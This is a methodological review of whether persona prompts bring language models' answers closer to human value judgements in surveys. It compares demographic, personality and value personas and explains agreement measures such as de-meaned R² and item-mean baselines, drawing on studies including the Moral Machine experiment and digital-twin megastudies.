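# Whether persona prompts bring language models closer to human value judgements, and what explains the effect

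## Persona prompts and the human judgements they are compared with

A persona prompt instructs a large language model to answer as a described person or kind of person. Social scientists use these prompts to simulate opinion polls, and market researchers use them to test questionnaires and products on invented customers. Much of this work concerns value judgements, which are answers about what is right, important or desirable. Two people may differ on these without either having a fact wrong. For example, they may agree on whether Portuguese law permits divorce but disagree on whether divorce can be justified.

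A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Its developers set those probabilities by training it on very large collections of text, then usually adjust them with examples and ratings from people so that the model follows instructions. The text that a user supplies is the prompt, and the model answers by continuing it one fragment at a time. A persona prompt affects the answer only by changing the text that the model continues, without retraining the model.

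### How a persona prompt is built

Most persona prompts have four parts: a description of the person, an instruction to answer as that person, a question, and a list of answer options. Suchecki and Florès (2026) give a complete example in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They described each of 14,000 real survey respondents with a list of 31 attributes. These were the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances (age, years of education, how well the household copes on its income and so on) and 21 answers about what matters to them, each labelled on a scale from "Very much like me" to "Not like me at all". The prompt starts with an instruction to role-play as a consumer with these attributes. The list comes next, followed by an instruction to answer from that perspective, a single question, such as how worried the person is about climate change, and five options. The model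 must return exactly one of them. Suchecki and Florès put every question to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini in a fresh call, so no answer could influence the next.

Other researchers fill the four parts differently. AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, described the persona in ordinary prose, using six attributes: region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. They put each question in four paraphrases, drew five answers to each and kept the majority answer. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, sorted common wordings into nine types, which combine three ways of introducing the persona with three ways of indicating the group. The persona can be introduced by direct address ("You are a..."), a request to think of someone, or an imitation interview. The group can be named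 ("a Hispanic woman"), listed as a category and a value ("a person of gender female"), or implied by a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia").

The simpler way to read a model's answer is to record the option it writes, and the other is to use the probabilities it assigns to the options. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used the probability of each answer letter, set refusals aside and rescaled the rest to add up to one. This gives a distribution of answers to a single question, which researchers can compare with the distribution of answers in a human group.

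To say that a persona helps, one needs something to compare it with. The natural comparison is a no-persona prompt, with the same question, options and format but no description. Studies do not always use it. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, for instance, compared their personas with instructions to answer as a typical human, as a typical person from a named country, or as a person with given demographic attributes. All of these are already role-play of a sort, so an improvement over them answers a slightly different question from an improvement over the bare item. (An item is one survey question, or one case for judgement.)

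### Three descriptions of one respondent

Persona prompts describe people in three main ways. A demographic persona lists attributes such as age, sex, education, country or party. A personality persona describes traits, usually the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, and neuroticism, which is a tendency to worry and low mood. These traits describe how someone tends to feel and behave, but not what they think is right. A value persona states what the person considers important.

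Many value personas draw on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguished ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Respondents read short portraits of imaginary people and mark how much each one resembles them, rather than rating the values by name. Some respondents see themselves in nearly every portrait, so researchers commonly subtract a person's average across the ten values from their score on each. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) applies this correction to both people and models. A finer version of the scheme has 19 values. One of the prompts in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) summarises how much a user prioritises each of the 19, with labels from "Strongly prioritizes" down to "Much lower priority".

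Suppose a persona prompt describes an invented respondent, Teresa, who lives in a small town in Portugal. The description is followed by a World Values Survey question about whether divorce can be justified, answered on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Only the description changes from one prompt to another.

| Kind of persona | Description of Teresa | What the model has to supply |
|---|---|---|
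| Demographic | You are a married woman of 58 in a small Portuguese town. You left school at fifteen and work in a bakery. | What people in these circumstances tend to think about divorce |
| Personality | You are orderly and dependable, warm but rather quiet, easily worried, and happier with the familiar than with the new. | Whether such a temperament has any bearing on divorce |
| Value | Keeping up the customs of your family and religion is very important to you. So is making your own decisions. Wealth and excitement matter little. | How custom and personal freedom weigh against each other in this case |

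The third description looks the most informative, but it does not settle the matter, because Teresa's two strongest values conflict and neither mentions marriage. If it had included the sentence "You believe that marriage is for life", the model would have had almost nothing to work out. The line between stating a value and stating an answer is easy to cross. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) draws it between values, which are relatively stable principles about what is desirable, and preferences, which are choices in a particular context. In the paper's experiments with web-browsing agents, universalism counts as a value and "choose vegan options" as a preference.

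Researchers can also base value personas on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from World Values Survey answers. Its first dimension runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values. Its second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and participation. The map is best known for placing whole countries, but it is built from individuals' answers. Abels and colleagues turned each respondent's answers to the map's questions into short descriptions, gave these to a model as a persona, and then asked it other questions from the same survey.

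### Persona, personalisation and forecasting

A prompt can describe a person, say Teresa, for three purposes. With a persona, the model is told to answer as Teresa. With personalisation, the model is told that Teresa is the user and adapts its reply to her. With forecasting, the model is asked to predict what Teresa would say. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a question about driving. A model playing a 20-year-old American woman is asked "are you old enough to drive?", a model whose user is such a woman is asked "am I old enough to drive?", and a third model is asked about her in the third person. All three should give the same answer because the question is factual.

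This agreement does not hold for divorce. If Teresa asks whether divorce can be justified, it is far from clear that a good assistant should repeat her own opinion to her. But a forecast of her opinion is right if it matches what she thinks, whatever the model would say in its own voice.

These different requests can also produce different results. Wedgwood and colleagues put 101 items from the World Values Survey to four models, for 13 combinations of language and country. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much closer each wording brought a model's answers to those of the country's respondents, compared with the model's plain English answers. For GPT-5.4, the average gain was 0.007 when the user mentioned a country, 0.031 when the model had to answer as if from that country, and 0.073 when it had to predict what someone from there would say. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the wording hardly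 mattered, with all three gains between 0.018 and 0.019. This evidence suggests that a result for one request can't be applied to another without a test, which is a problem because researchers mix them freely. For example, one of the alternative instructions that Abels and colleagues tried for their personas begins with the word "Predict".

Expert personas ("you are a skilled mathematician") are meant instead to improve task performance, but they do not always do so. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 71.6 to 68.0 per cent with even the shortest expert persona.

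### The human answers

Most of the human judgements come from two large international surveys. In the World Values Survey, samples of the general population around the world answer questions on religion, family, politics, work and ethics. Its seventh wave, which began in 2017, has 259 questions, and the divorce item belongs to a series that also covers bribery, tax cheating and suicide. The European Social Survey uses strict probability samples, which means that interviewers approach people selected at random, not people who volunteer. Suchecki and Florès used a file from its eleventh round that covers 28 countries. The survey includes 21 of Schwartz's portraits, so a researcher can build a value persona from a respondent's own answers and check it against the same respondent's views on immigration or income differences. But the survey has no Big Five questionnaire, so researchers cannot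 use it to test whether personality or values describe those people better.

Both surveys mix value judgements with people's reports of their health, life satisfaction and trust in the police. Wedgwood and colleagues left out life satisfaction and self-rated health, reasoning that such items make little sense for a model, while Abels and colleagues kept both in their test set. An average over a whole survey can therefore rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with values.

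OpinionQA covers only the United States. Santurkar and colleagues built it from 15 Pew Research Center polls. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions, with the answers of the public as a whole and of 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.

The Moral Machine dataset records decisions about specific cases rather than the opinions collected in surveys. For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) built a website where visitors chose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident, such as passengers or pedestrians, the young or the old, and people crossing legally or jaywalkers. They collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, but the visitors were self-selected and do not represent any national population. Of these visitors, 492,921 also gave their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion.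 None of these six attributes reversed the direction of any preference, and all their effects were below 0.1, compared with 0.49 for the preference for sparing the young over the old. This is a reason for caution about demographic personas for these dilemmas, such as the seven-factor personas in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), because real people's choices differ so little by most of those factors. Choices differ more between countries, which fall into three clusters that broadly agree with the Inglehart–Welzel map.

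ValuePrism needs more care because GPT-4 generated most of it. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) started from 31,000 situations that people had written, such as telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings. GPT-4 then generated 218,000 values, rights and duties that bear on these situations, and marked whether each supports or opposes the action. In this example, honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it. Human annotators checked a tenth of the material, and all three annotators approved 91 per cent of the entries they saw. In a separate exercise, 613 people said whether they agreed with 683 of the entries, spread over 100 situations. Only this exercise recorded people's own views, so a model that reproduces the rest of ValuePrism is agreeing with GPT-4.

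### Silicon samples and after

The practice took shape in 2023, when Argyle, Busby and colleagues published *Out of One, Many*. They gave GPT-3 short first-person life stories built from the records of real American survey respondents, then compared its answers with those of the respondents. They called the simulated respondents "silicon samples" and presented the model as a proxy for "specific human sub-populations" rather than for individual people.

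A month later, Santurkar and colleagues studied whose opinions a model gives when nobody assigns it a persona. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all long since superseded. Most models' opinions were about as far from the American public's as Democrats' are from Republicans' on climate change. The researchers then used demographic personas to steer the models towards the opinions of 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. Most models moved modestly closer to the group they were steered towards, but those that had matched some groups better than others still did. The test was generous because it counted the best of three persona wordings for each question.

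Later work has not settled the matter. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the findings mixed and looks for part of the explanation in how much more people agree with one another on some questions than on others. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), the author looked for silicon samples that predicted correlations in one half of a human sample better than the other half did. The set-ups that most often succeeded contained little or no demographic information, even though the method is supposed to work by describing the respondent.

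Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether persona prompts bring a model's answers closer to human value judgements than its answers to the same items without a persona, and which kind of description helps most. The answer may differ for national averages, the spread of opinion and individuals. The second is what causes any gain. The model may be doing value modelling, which means using the description to work out what a person with Teresa's values would judge, even on subjects the description never mentions. Or the gain may come from the prompt's wording or the test's setup, and would then disappear with different wording or a harder comparison.

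## What counts as agreement with human judgements

Suppose a thousand Portuguese adults say how far divorce can be justified, and a model answers the same question a thousand times, once with each respondent's persona. The model's answers can agree with the human ones in three ways. Their average can match the human average. The share of answers at each point on the scale can be the same. Or each answer can match that of the person whose persona the model received, so that if a respondent is stricter than average about divorce, the model is too when given her persona.

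In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) call these item-mean, distributional and individual fidelity. The item mean is the average human answer to an item, and a person's deviation is their answer minus that mean. If the mean for divorce is 70 on a scale from 0 to 100 and Teresa answers 60, her deviation is −10.

Predictions can match human answers at one level but not at another. Suppose a perfect set of predictions for the divorce item is shuffled at random among the thousand people. The average and spread stay the same, but Teresa now has someone else's answer. Suppose also that people who judge divorce harshly tend to judge euthanasia harshly. If the predictions for a euthanasia item are shuffled separately, that link disappears, even though each item keeps the right average and spread. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*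 (2026) argues more generally that most serious uses of survey data concern how answers relate to one another, and that matching answers one question at a time cannot show whether those relationships are preserved.

### The measures

Survey scales differ in length, so researchers often convert every answer to a common scale from 0 to 100:

> converted answer = 100 × (answer − lowest option) / (highest option − lowest option)

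An answer of 4 on the ten-point divorce scale becomes 33.3. The simplest measure of agreement is then the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between prediction and answer:

> MAE = (1/n) × Σ |prediction − answer|

Many studies report 100 minus the mean absolute error and call it accuracy, which makes predictions look better than they are. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 studies with "digital twins", which are models prompted with a long record of one real person's survey answers. Answers drawn at random from the scale scored 62.9 out of 100 in these studies. Mean absolute error also doesn't show why predictions are wrong. A model that misjudges the average answer can have the same error as a model that can't tell people apart.

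Other studies count only exact matches, which can penalise an accurate model. Suppose that Teresa, if asked many times, would call divorce "rarely" justified half the time, "sometimes" justified 30 per cent of the time and "never" justified 20 per cent of the time, and that on the day of the interview she said "never". A model that reproduced these probabilities perfectly would offer "rarely" as its best guess and score zero, while a model that always said "never" would score full marks despite giving no probability to the answers she would choose 80 per cent of the time. Wang, Chen and Wen (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, prove that exact matching can rank a worse model above a perfect one whenever the recorded answer is not the person's most likely one.

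For the spread of answers, the usual measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares two sets of shares, P for the humans and Q for the model, with their midpoint M:

> JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = ½ (P + Q) and KL(P, M) = Σ P(i) × log₂ [P(i) / M(i)]

The sum runs over the answer options. The result is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. For example, if people split 50, 30 and 20 per cent over three options and the model splits 60, 30 and 10, the divergence is 0.016. Some papers instead report the square root, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0.125 in this example, so figures from two papers may not be comparable.

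This measure treats options as unordered labels. If everyone answers 5 on the divorce scale, a model that always answers 6 and one that always answers 10 both get the worst possible score. The Wasserstein distance accounts for order by measuring how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the human answers, which is one step in the first case and five in the second. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) therefore uses the Jensen–Shannon distance for unordered answers and the Wasserstein distance for ordered ones. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) divides the gap into a mismatch of averages and a mismatch of spread, because a prompt can fix one without changing the other.

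Whether a model appears to agree with humans can depend on the measure. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models with human experts on security surveys. Agreement looked high under a Jensen–Shannon measure but fell sharply for most models under a chi-square measure, which gives more weight to gaps on rarely chosen options. Measures of this kind compare only the overall distribution of answers, so even a strict one cannot show whether the model's answer for a given person matches that person's own.

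De-meaned R² keeps them. Ahn and colleagues subtract the human item mean from every answer and every prediction, then take the squared correlation between the two sets of deviations over all pairs of persons and items:

> de-meaned R² = [correlation of (answer − item mean) with (prediction − item mean)]²

The squared correlation runs from 0 to 1, and only predictions that carry information about how people differ on the same item can raise it. Scale doesn't affect it, so predicted deviations that are all three times too large still score 1. Squaring also removes the sign, so a model that exactly reversed every person's deviation would score 1, and the researcher has to check that the correlation is positive.

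### A worked example

A hypothetical survey asks whether three things can be justified: divorce, euthanasia, and claiming a benefit one has no right to. The mean answers are 70, 50 and 30. Half the sample answers like Teresa and half like a neighbour, Rui, and every answer is 10 points from the item's mean.

| Answers or predictions | Teresa | Rui | 100 − MAE | Jensen–Shannon | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
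| Real answers | 60, 40, 40 | 80, 60, 20 | | | |
| The item mean for everyone | 70, 50, 30 | 70, 50, 30 | 90 | 1 | 0 (no differences to correlate) |
| Real answers, dealt out at random for each item | Hers or Rui's, by chance | His or Teresa's, by chance | 90 | 0 | about 0 |
| Every direction right, deviations of 25 | 45, 25, 55 | 95, 75, 5 | 85 | 1 | 1 |

The item-mean baseline predicts each person's answer to an item as the average of the other people's answers. In this example, it scores 90 out of 100 using only three numbers and no information about Teresa, Rui or anyone else in particular. A persona study that reports an accuracy of 90 therefore shows nothing about personas unless it also reports the baseline's score.

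By contrast, the model in the last row of the table correctly predicts, for every person and every item, whether the answer falls above or below the average. It still scores 5 points lower than the list of means, because its predictions are too far from the average. When a person's answer is uncertain, predicting near the middle gives the lowest expected mean absolute error.

But predictions with a de-meaned R² of 1 can still be wrong, and these miss every answer by 15 points. A researcher who relied on them would describe a country split between people who reject euthanasia and people who largely accept it, when real answers range only from 40 to 60. Multiplying the predicted deviations by 0.4 would make every prediction exact, but nobody could find that number without some human answers. So a study that makes claims about individuals needs both measures.

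A third kind of score, the correlation across one person's answers, can mislead even more. The item means correlate at 0.87 with Teresa's three answers because she, like most people, finds divorce easier to justify than benefit fraud. The model that correctly predicts the direction of all her deviations correlates at only 0.19. The item means also scored higher in real data. Ahn and colleagues computed this correlation for each of 1,567 participants in the studies by Peng and colleagues, and it averaged 0.35 for the model and 0.415 for the item means.

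In practice, too, correlation across people can change a lot while accuracy hardly changes. Peng and colleagues compared two kinds of persona for GPT-4.1. For one of their outcomes, a rating of how much people feel they lack control, the correlation between predictions and answers was 0.105 with one kind and 0.555 with the other, while accuracy was 89.2 and 90.7, respectively.

### The item-mean baseline against real models

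Few studies have made the comparison that the example calls for. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers that propose, use or test language models as stand-ins for people. Among the 52 empirical papers that supported the practice, the strongest check was on averages or something similar in 35 and on the distribution in 11. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers over several questions. All six reported an average error or rate of agreement, but predicting each item's mean can also score well on these measures, and none of the six reported that baseline. The review's criteria are narrow, and some of the 35 papers evaluate personalisation in other ways. Few studies make the comparison partly because, as *RADIUS* (2026) points out, individual measures require a real respondent for every simulated one, and researchers rarely have such pairs.

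Ahn and colleagues then supplied the missing baseline for four public datasets, using predictions from the original researchers' models. The first dataset, which they call the Megastudy, consists of the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues. The second, Twin-2K-500, is the survey of 2,058 Americans, with more than 500 questions, that provided the personas for those studies. The third, ANES, is an American election survey, which they used with the GPT-3 predictions from the original "silicon samples" paper. The fourth, SocSci210, is a collection of 210 social science experiments.

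| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES, 2016 | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned on other experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The baseline scored higher in all four, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points. The datasets define accuracy differently, so the rows are not comparable. These are not current models, but newer ones did no better within the Megastudy, where GPT-5 reached a de-meaned R² of 2.2 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro 2.8 per cent.

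The baseline uses other people's answers to the same question, which the model never sees. This makes the comparison unfair if the question is whether the model is useful, because a researcher who wants to simulate a survey that nobody has run has no item means to use. For this reason, another team that Ahn and colleagues cite left such baselines out of its own evaluation. But accuracy studies usually lead readers to infer that a high score shows the model has captured the individual, and the score can't show that if a prediction that ignores the individual scores higher.

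How well the digital twins in Twin-2K-500 match people depends on the measure of agreement. Their creators reported that the twins were about 72 per cent accurate, which was 88 per cent of the accuracy with which participants reproduced their own earlier answers. Peng and colleagues put new questions to the same people and their twins, and found that the correlation between their answers across people averaged only 0.20 per outcome. The two results are compatible because predictions can score well on accuracy without capturing how people differ. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the first evaluation, the twins reached 89.0 per cent of the participants' own consistency, but predicting the mean answer to each item for everyone reached 92.6 per cent.

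Studies closer to value judgements have similar results. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models demographic personas and 16 World Values Survey questions. Their baseline was a lookup table that gave the most common answer among other respondents with the same attributes. The table matched a person's exact answer 38.8 per cent of the time. When the models had to give a single answer, they matched it between 17.0 per cent (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 24.9 per cent (Llama 3.3 70B) of the time.

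However, when Chen and colleagues asked the same models for a probability for each option, the pooled distributions came close to the human ones. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was between 0.037 and 0.046 for three of the models, whereas with single answers it had been between 0.23 and 0.38. The fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to produce a valid answer in this format. So the same model, on the same questions, can match the human distribution well or badly depending on how the researcher asks, and match individual people's answers poorly either way.

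*PrivacySIM* (2026) concerns decisions about personal data. Always predicting the most common answer was right 48.8 per cent of the time, compared with 40.4 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a persona, although the two methods were given different information.

### Shuffling the personas

Ahn and colleagues used a shuffle test to check whether the small de-meaned R², 4.44 per cent, could be due to chance. They randomly reassigned GPT-4.1's Megastudy predictions to other participants in the same study, so that its answers for one person's persona were scored against someone else's responses. Across 10,000 shuffles, the de-meaned R² averaged 0.002 per cent and never exceeded 0.036 per cent.

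The shuffle removes only the link between each persona and the person it describes. Each study keeps the same human answers and the same predictions, with the same averages and spread. If the 4.44 per cent had come from the model's general knowledge of the items, or from how the predictions were distributed, it would have survived the shuffle. It didn't, so it came from the personas. With an empty persona, the same model scored 0.10 per cent.

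The persona effect is real but small. With 108,160 pairs of answers and predictions, even a slight effect is clearly distinguishable from chance, so its size has to be judged separately. A de-meaned R² of 4.44 per cent corresponds to a correlation of 0.21. If deviations followed a bell curve, a model with that correlation would correctly pick the higher of two people's answers about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 by guessing.

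This also explains how a model's predictions can contain real information about individuals and still be less accurate than the item mean. Even after ideal rescaling, a correlation of 0.21 reduces the typical error (root mean square) by only about 2 per cent. The model also has to estimate the item means itself, and its estimates in the Megastudy were off by an average of 8.6 points, which can outweigh that small gain.

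The shuffle test doesn't show how the model used the persona. The model might have inferred what follows from a person's values, applied a stereotype about their age and party, or found a sentence in the description that nearly gave the answer. All three would produce predictions that fit the right person better than a stranger. Passing the test is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, to show that a model is modelling values.

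### How much there was to predict

Whether 5 per cent is a poor result depends on how much anyone could have predicted, because people are not perfectly consistent. If Teresa's distance from the average changed at random from month to month, no description of her could predict it, and a low score would not be evidence of a flaw in the model.

Repeated answers make it possible to measure this. The Twin-2K-500 participants answered some of the questions twice, usually about four weeks apart, and Ahn and colleagues analysed 49 of these items. The part of a deviation that recurs on both occasions is stable signal, and the part that changes is noise. They then divided the stable part in two:

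> deviation = person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

The person signal is someone's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others. Teresa, for example, may find most things hard to justify. The person-by-item signal is what remains in someone's answer to a particular question after accounting for that tendency. Teresa may be harsher on divorce than her general strictness would suggest, and more lenient on benefit fraud.

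Stable signal made up 61.2 per cent of the variance in deviations, and noise made up the other 38.8 per cent. No prediction made in advance can explain the noise, so 61.2 per cent is the most that a model could explain. GPT-4.1-mini explained 5.3 per cent, about a twelfth of that maximum, so most of the variance it missed was stable signal.

Of the 61.2 points of stable signal, 54.8 were person-by-item signal and only 6.4 were person signal, so people differed mostly in how they responded to particular questions. The model recovered about a third of the person signal and a tenth of the person-by-item signal. The participants' own earlier answers to the same items recovered 58 per cent of the person-by-item signal, falling short of 100 because those answers also contain noise. A simple regression on the same records, trained on other participants' answers, reached a de-meaned R² of 15.4 per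 cent, so the personas held more information than the model extracted.

The figure of a tenth should be applied to value judgements with care, because it averages over very different items. Ten of the 49 items asked participants how far they supported various policies. On these, the model recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 points of person-by-item signal, or about a quarter. On the 29 items outside the policy task, it recovered 0.4 of 49.7 points. A persona can help predict an answer only if it contains something relevant to the question, and someone's politics and personality are far more relevant to their view of a policy than to their response to an experiment about biased reasoning. The overall result therefore probably understates how much the same personas would help predict moral and political opinions, though even on the policy-support items the model missed about three-quarters of the signal.

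Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) found much stronger agreement in a German study, *Synthetic Personalities*. They built personas from up to 766 survey answers per person and tested three open-weight models on 183 further questions. Qwen 3 did best, with a correlation across people of 0.59, averaged over questions. But they divided the questions between persona and test at random, so a persona could include answers to questions very similar to a test question. Only seven of the 183 test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality, while most dealt with matters such as work, housing, migration and income.

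### When only the population matters

Many users of persona prompts want to know what people in Portugal think about divorce, rather than what Teresa thinks. For that purpose, her simulated answer can be wrong as long as the errors across personas cancel out. Ahn and colleagues accept this, and argue that the level of agreement a study must show depends on its claim. A claim about a population average requires matching the item means, a claim about how common each answer is requires matching the distribution, and only predictions about specific people require matching individual deviations. A low de-meaned R² is therefore not a good reason to dismiss a simulated opinion poll.

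However, the lower levels are not automatically safe. Across the Megastudy items, GPT-4.1's averages correlated at 0.77 with the human averages, so it predicted fairly well which items draw higher answers. But the typical spread of its predictions was only 63 per cent of the human spread. Peng and colleagues calculate that a twin-based estimate of an average answer was about as accurate as asking ten people, a sample too small for most pollsters to publish. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) develops this comparison into a formal measure for yes-or-no questions.

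There is a further complication, which brings individual agreement back in. A researcher can't know that the simulated average is right without asking some real people. Once their answers are available, the sensible course is to combine the two sources, and there is a standard way to do it:

> estimate = λ × (average prediction for many people) + average of (answer − λ × prediction) for the people interviewed

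The second term corrects the model's bias, and λ sets how much weight the predictions get. Let ρ be the correlation between predictions and answers across people. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that the predictions can reduce the variance of the estimate by a share of at most ρ², compared with using the human answers alone, even with unlimited simulated respondents and the best choice of λ. A model that gets the average right but doesn't track differences between people has a ρ of zero, so it doesn't reduce the variance. The exaggerating model in the worked example has a ρ of 1 for each item, so it would be ideal for this purpose.

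A hundred interviews supplemented by digital twins would be worth about 104 interviews without them at the Megastudy's average correlation of 0.197, and about 153 at the German study's 0.59. The correlation, ρ, has to exceed 0.32 to replace a tenth of the interviews in a planned survey, and 0.71 to replace half.

Wang and colleagues also show with real data that agreement on average effects can differ greatly from agreement on individual responses. In one of 12 behavioural experiments, on how framing affects choices, GPT-4.1-mini twins reproduced the average human effect fairly well (0.94 standard deviations, against 0.76 for the humans). But once the effect of the framing was removed, the correlation between the twins' responses and those of their own humans was 0.003. Another experiment had the highest correlation of the 12, at 0.26, but the twins' average effect ran in the opposite direction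 to the humans'.

This limit also applies to more encouraging claims about correction. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports that as few as 100 human responses can bring simulated population estimates to within 5 per cent bias, a large improvement on the uncorrected model. But a random sample of 100 people gives an unbiased estimate by itself, so the method should be judged by how much precision the simulated responses add, which again depends on ρ.

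Comparisons between countries have the same problem. If most countries' averages on an item are close to the world average, a model that predicts the world average for every country will score well without using any information about Portugal. A national persona adds information only if it helps the model predict how Portugal differs from other countries. One test is to compute de-meaned R² with countries in place of people, subtracting the world average for each item. Another is to shuffle the predictions among countries, since the predictions for Portugal should fit Portugal's averages better than Japan's.

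## Demographic and national personas

Telling a model that Teresa is 58, married, Portuguese and employed in a bakery will bring its answer about divorce closer to hers only if three things are true. People in her circumstances must judge divorce differently from other people, because otherwise the description carries no information about her view. The model must have learned how they differ. And the prompt must get the model to use what it has learned instead of giving its default answer. Rewording the prompt won't help if the model hasn't learned how these groups differ, and even a better model won't help if they don't differ.

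### How much a person's attributes explain

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024), Hu and Collier used linear regression to test how well facts about people predict the labels they give to texts, on tasks where people disagree. On many of these tasks, such facts explained less than 10 per cent of the variance in the labels. Some of the variance comes from the texts themselves, since nearly everyone finds a threat more offensive than a thank-you note, so the figure understates how far attributes explain disagreement between people. Even so, these attributes give a persona prompt little information for predicting the labels.

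They then gave models personas and asked them survey questions whose answers can be predicted from personal attributes to varying degrees. Personas had little effect on questions where the attributes predicted people's answers poorly. On questions where the attributes were more predictive, large models tuned on human preferences captured up to 81 per cent of the variance that the attributes could explain. The models date from early 2024 and are long out of date, but the same limit applies to newer ones, because attributes such as age and income carry only limited information about a person's answers.

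On political questions, party is the clearest exception to this weak link. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) takes a survey's overall result as an estimate of a group's answer and calculates how many real members of the group a pollster would have to interview to do as well. The number was 11 for party groups in one set of polls and 36 for twenty demographic and political groups in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. When opinion splits evenly between two options, an estimate from 11 interviews is typically off by about 15 points and one from 36 by about 8. Party groups therefore lay roughly twice as far from the overall result as the General Social Survey groups did, although the questions differed.

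People choose a party partly for its values, so a persona that names a party is partly a demographic persona and partly a value persona. Party also does not matter for every kind of judgement. In the Moral Machine data, conservatives and progressives made more similar choices than older and younger visitors did.

### The same question with and without a persona

Researchers disagree about whether models have learned these associations and can use them. In *Missing the Margins*, Sen, Lutz and colleagues reviewed 211 papers on how well models represent demographic groups and found that 29 per cent reached positive conclusions.

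In an early, large comparison, *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) had 17 models, all now obsolete, classify texts for toxicity, hate speech, sentiment or the author's stance. The models classified the texts with and without a profile of gender, race, age, education and politics. Adding the profile changed a large share of the answers, more than 80 per cent in the most extreme case, and raised accuracy by up to 8 points. But none of the changes was consistent across all the models, so a gain needs careful interpretation.

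It is hard to credit all of that gain to demographic knowledge, because only two of the seven datasets came with the raters' real profiles. For the other five, Beck and colleagues borrowed profiles from one of those two, attached five to each text and took a majority vote over the model's answers. A borrowed profile can't match a model to the people who rated the text, but taking a vote over five slightly different prompts may improve accuracy by itself. On the two datasets with real profiles, the researchers also predicted individual raters' labels, and the profile raised the accuracy of InstructGPT and OPT-IML by 1 to 4 percentage points.

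Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, ran a cleaner test. They had two models answer 31 World Values Survey items on behalf of real American respondents, for a total of more than 70,000 respondent-item pairs. Each model answered every item twice, once with up to eight facts about the respondent in the prompt (gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity) and once with none. The question wording, answer options and format were identical both times.

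| Model | Exact matches, no persona | Exact matches, persona | Partial credit, no persona | Partial credit, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B (2023) | 37.0% | 36.6% | 62.1 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 39.1% | 39.8% | 62.7 | 62.7 |
| Random guessing | 27.3% | | 53.7 | |

The partial-credit score runs from 0 to 100 and gives more credit for a near miss on an ordered scale than for a distant one. The persona did not significantly change either model's overall scores, although the paper's abstract reports significant degradation "in many cases". It had little effect on the results for most items but a large effect on a few. For example, it increased both models' exact matches on confidence in the United Nations.

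The no-persona prompt is harder to beat than it looks. With little randomness in its answers, a model without a persona gives the same answer for nearly every respondent, so its score is close to the share of respondents who gave that answer. Adding eight facts about each respondent did not improve on this score. Those facts may still have carried some information about how people differ, but Taday Morocho and colleagues did not compute a measure that would show it, such as de-meaned R². Both models were also small, and the researchers used only one wording for the persona. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* found that wording can affect such results considerably.

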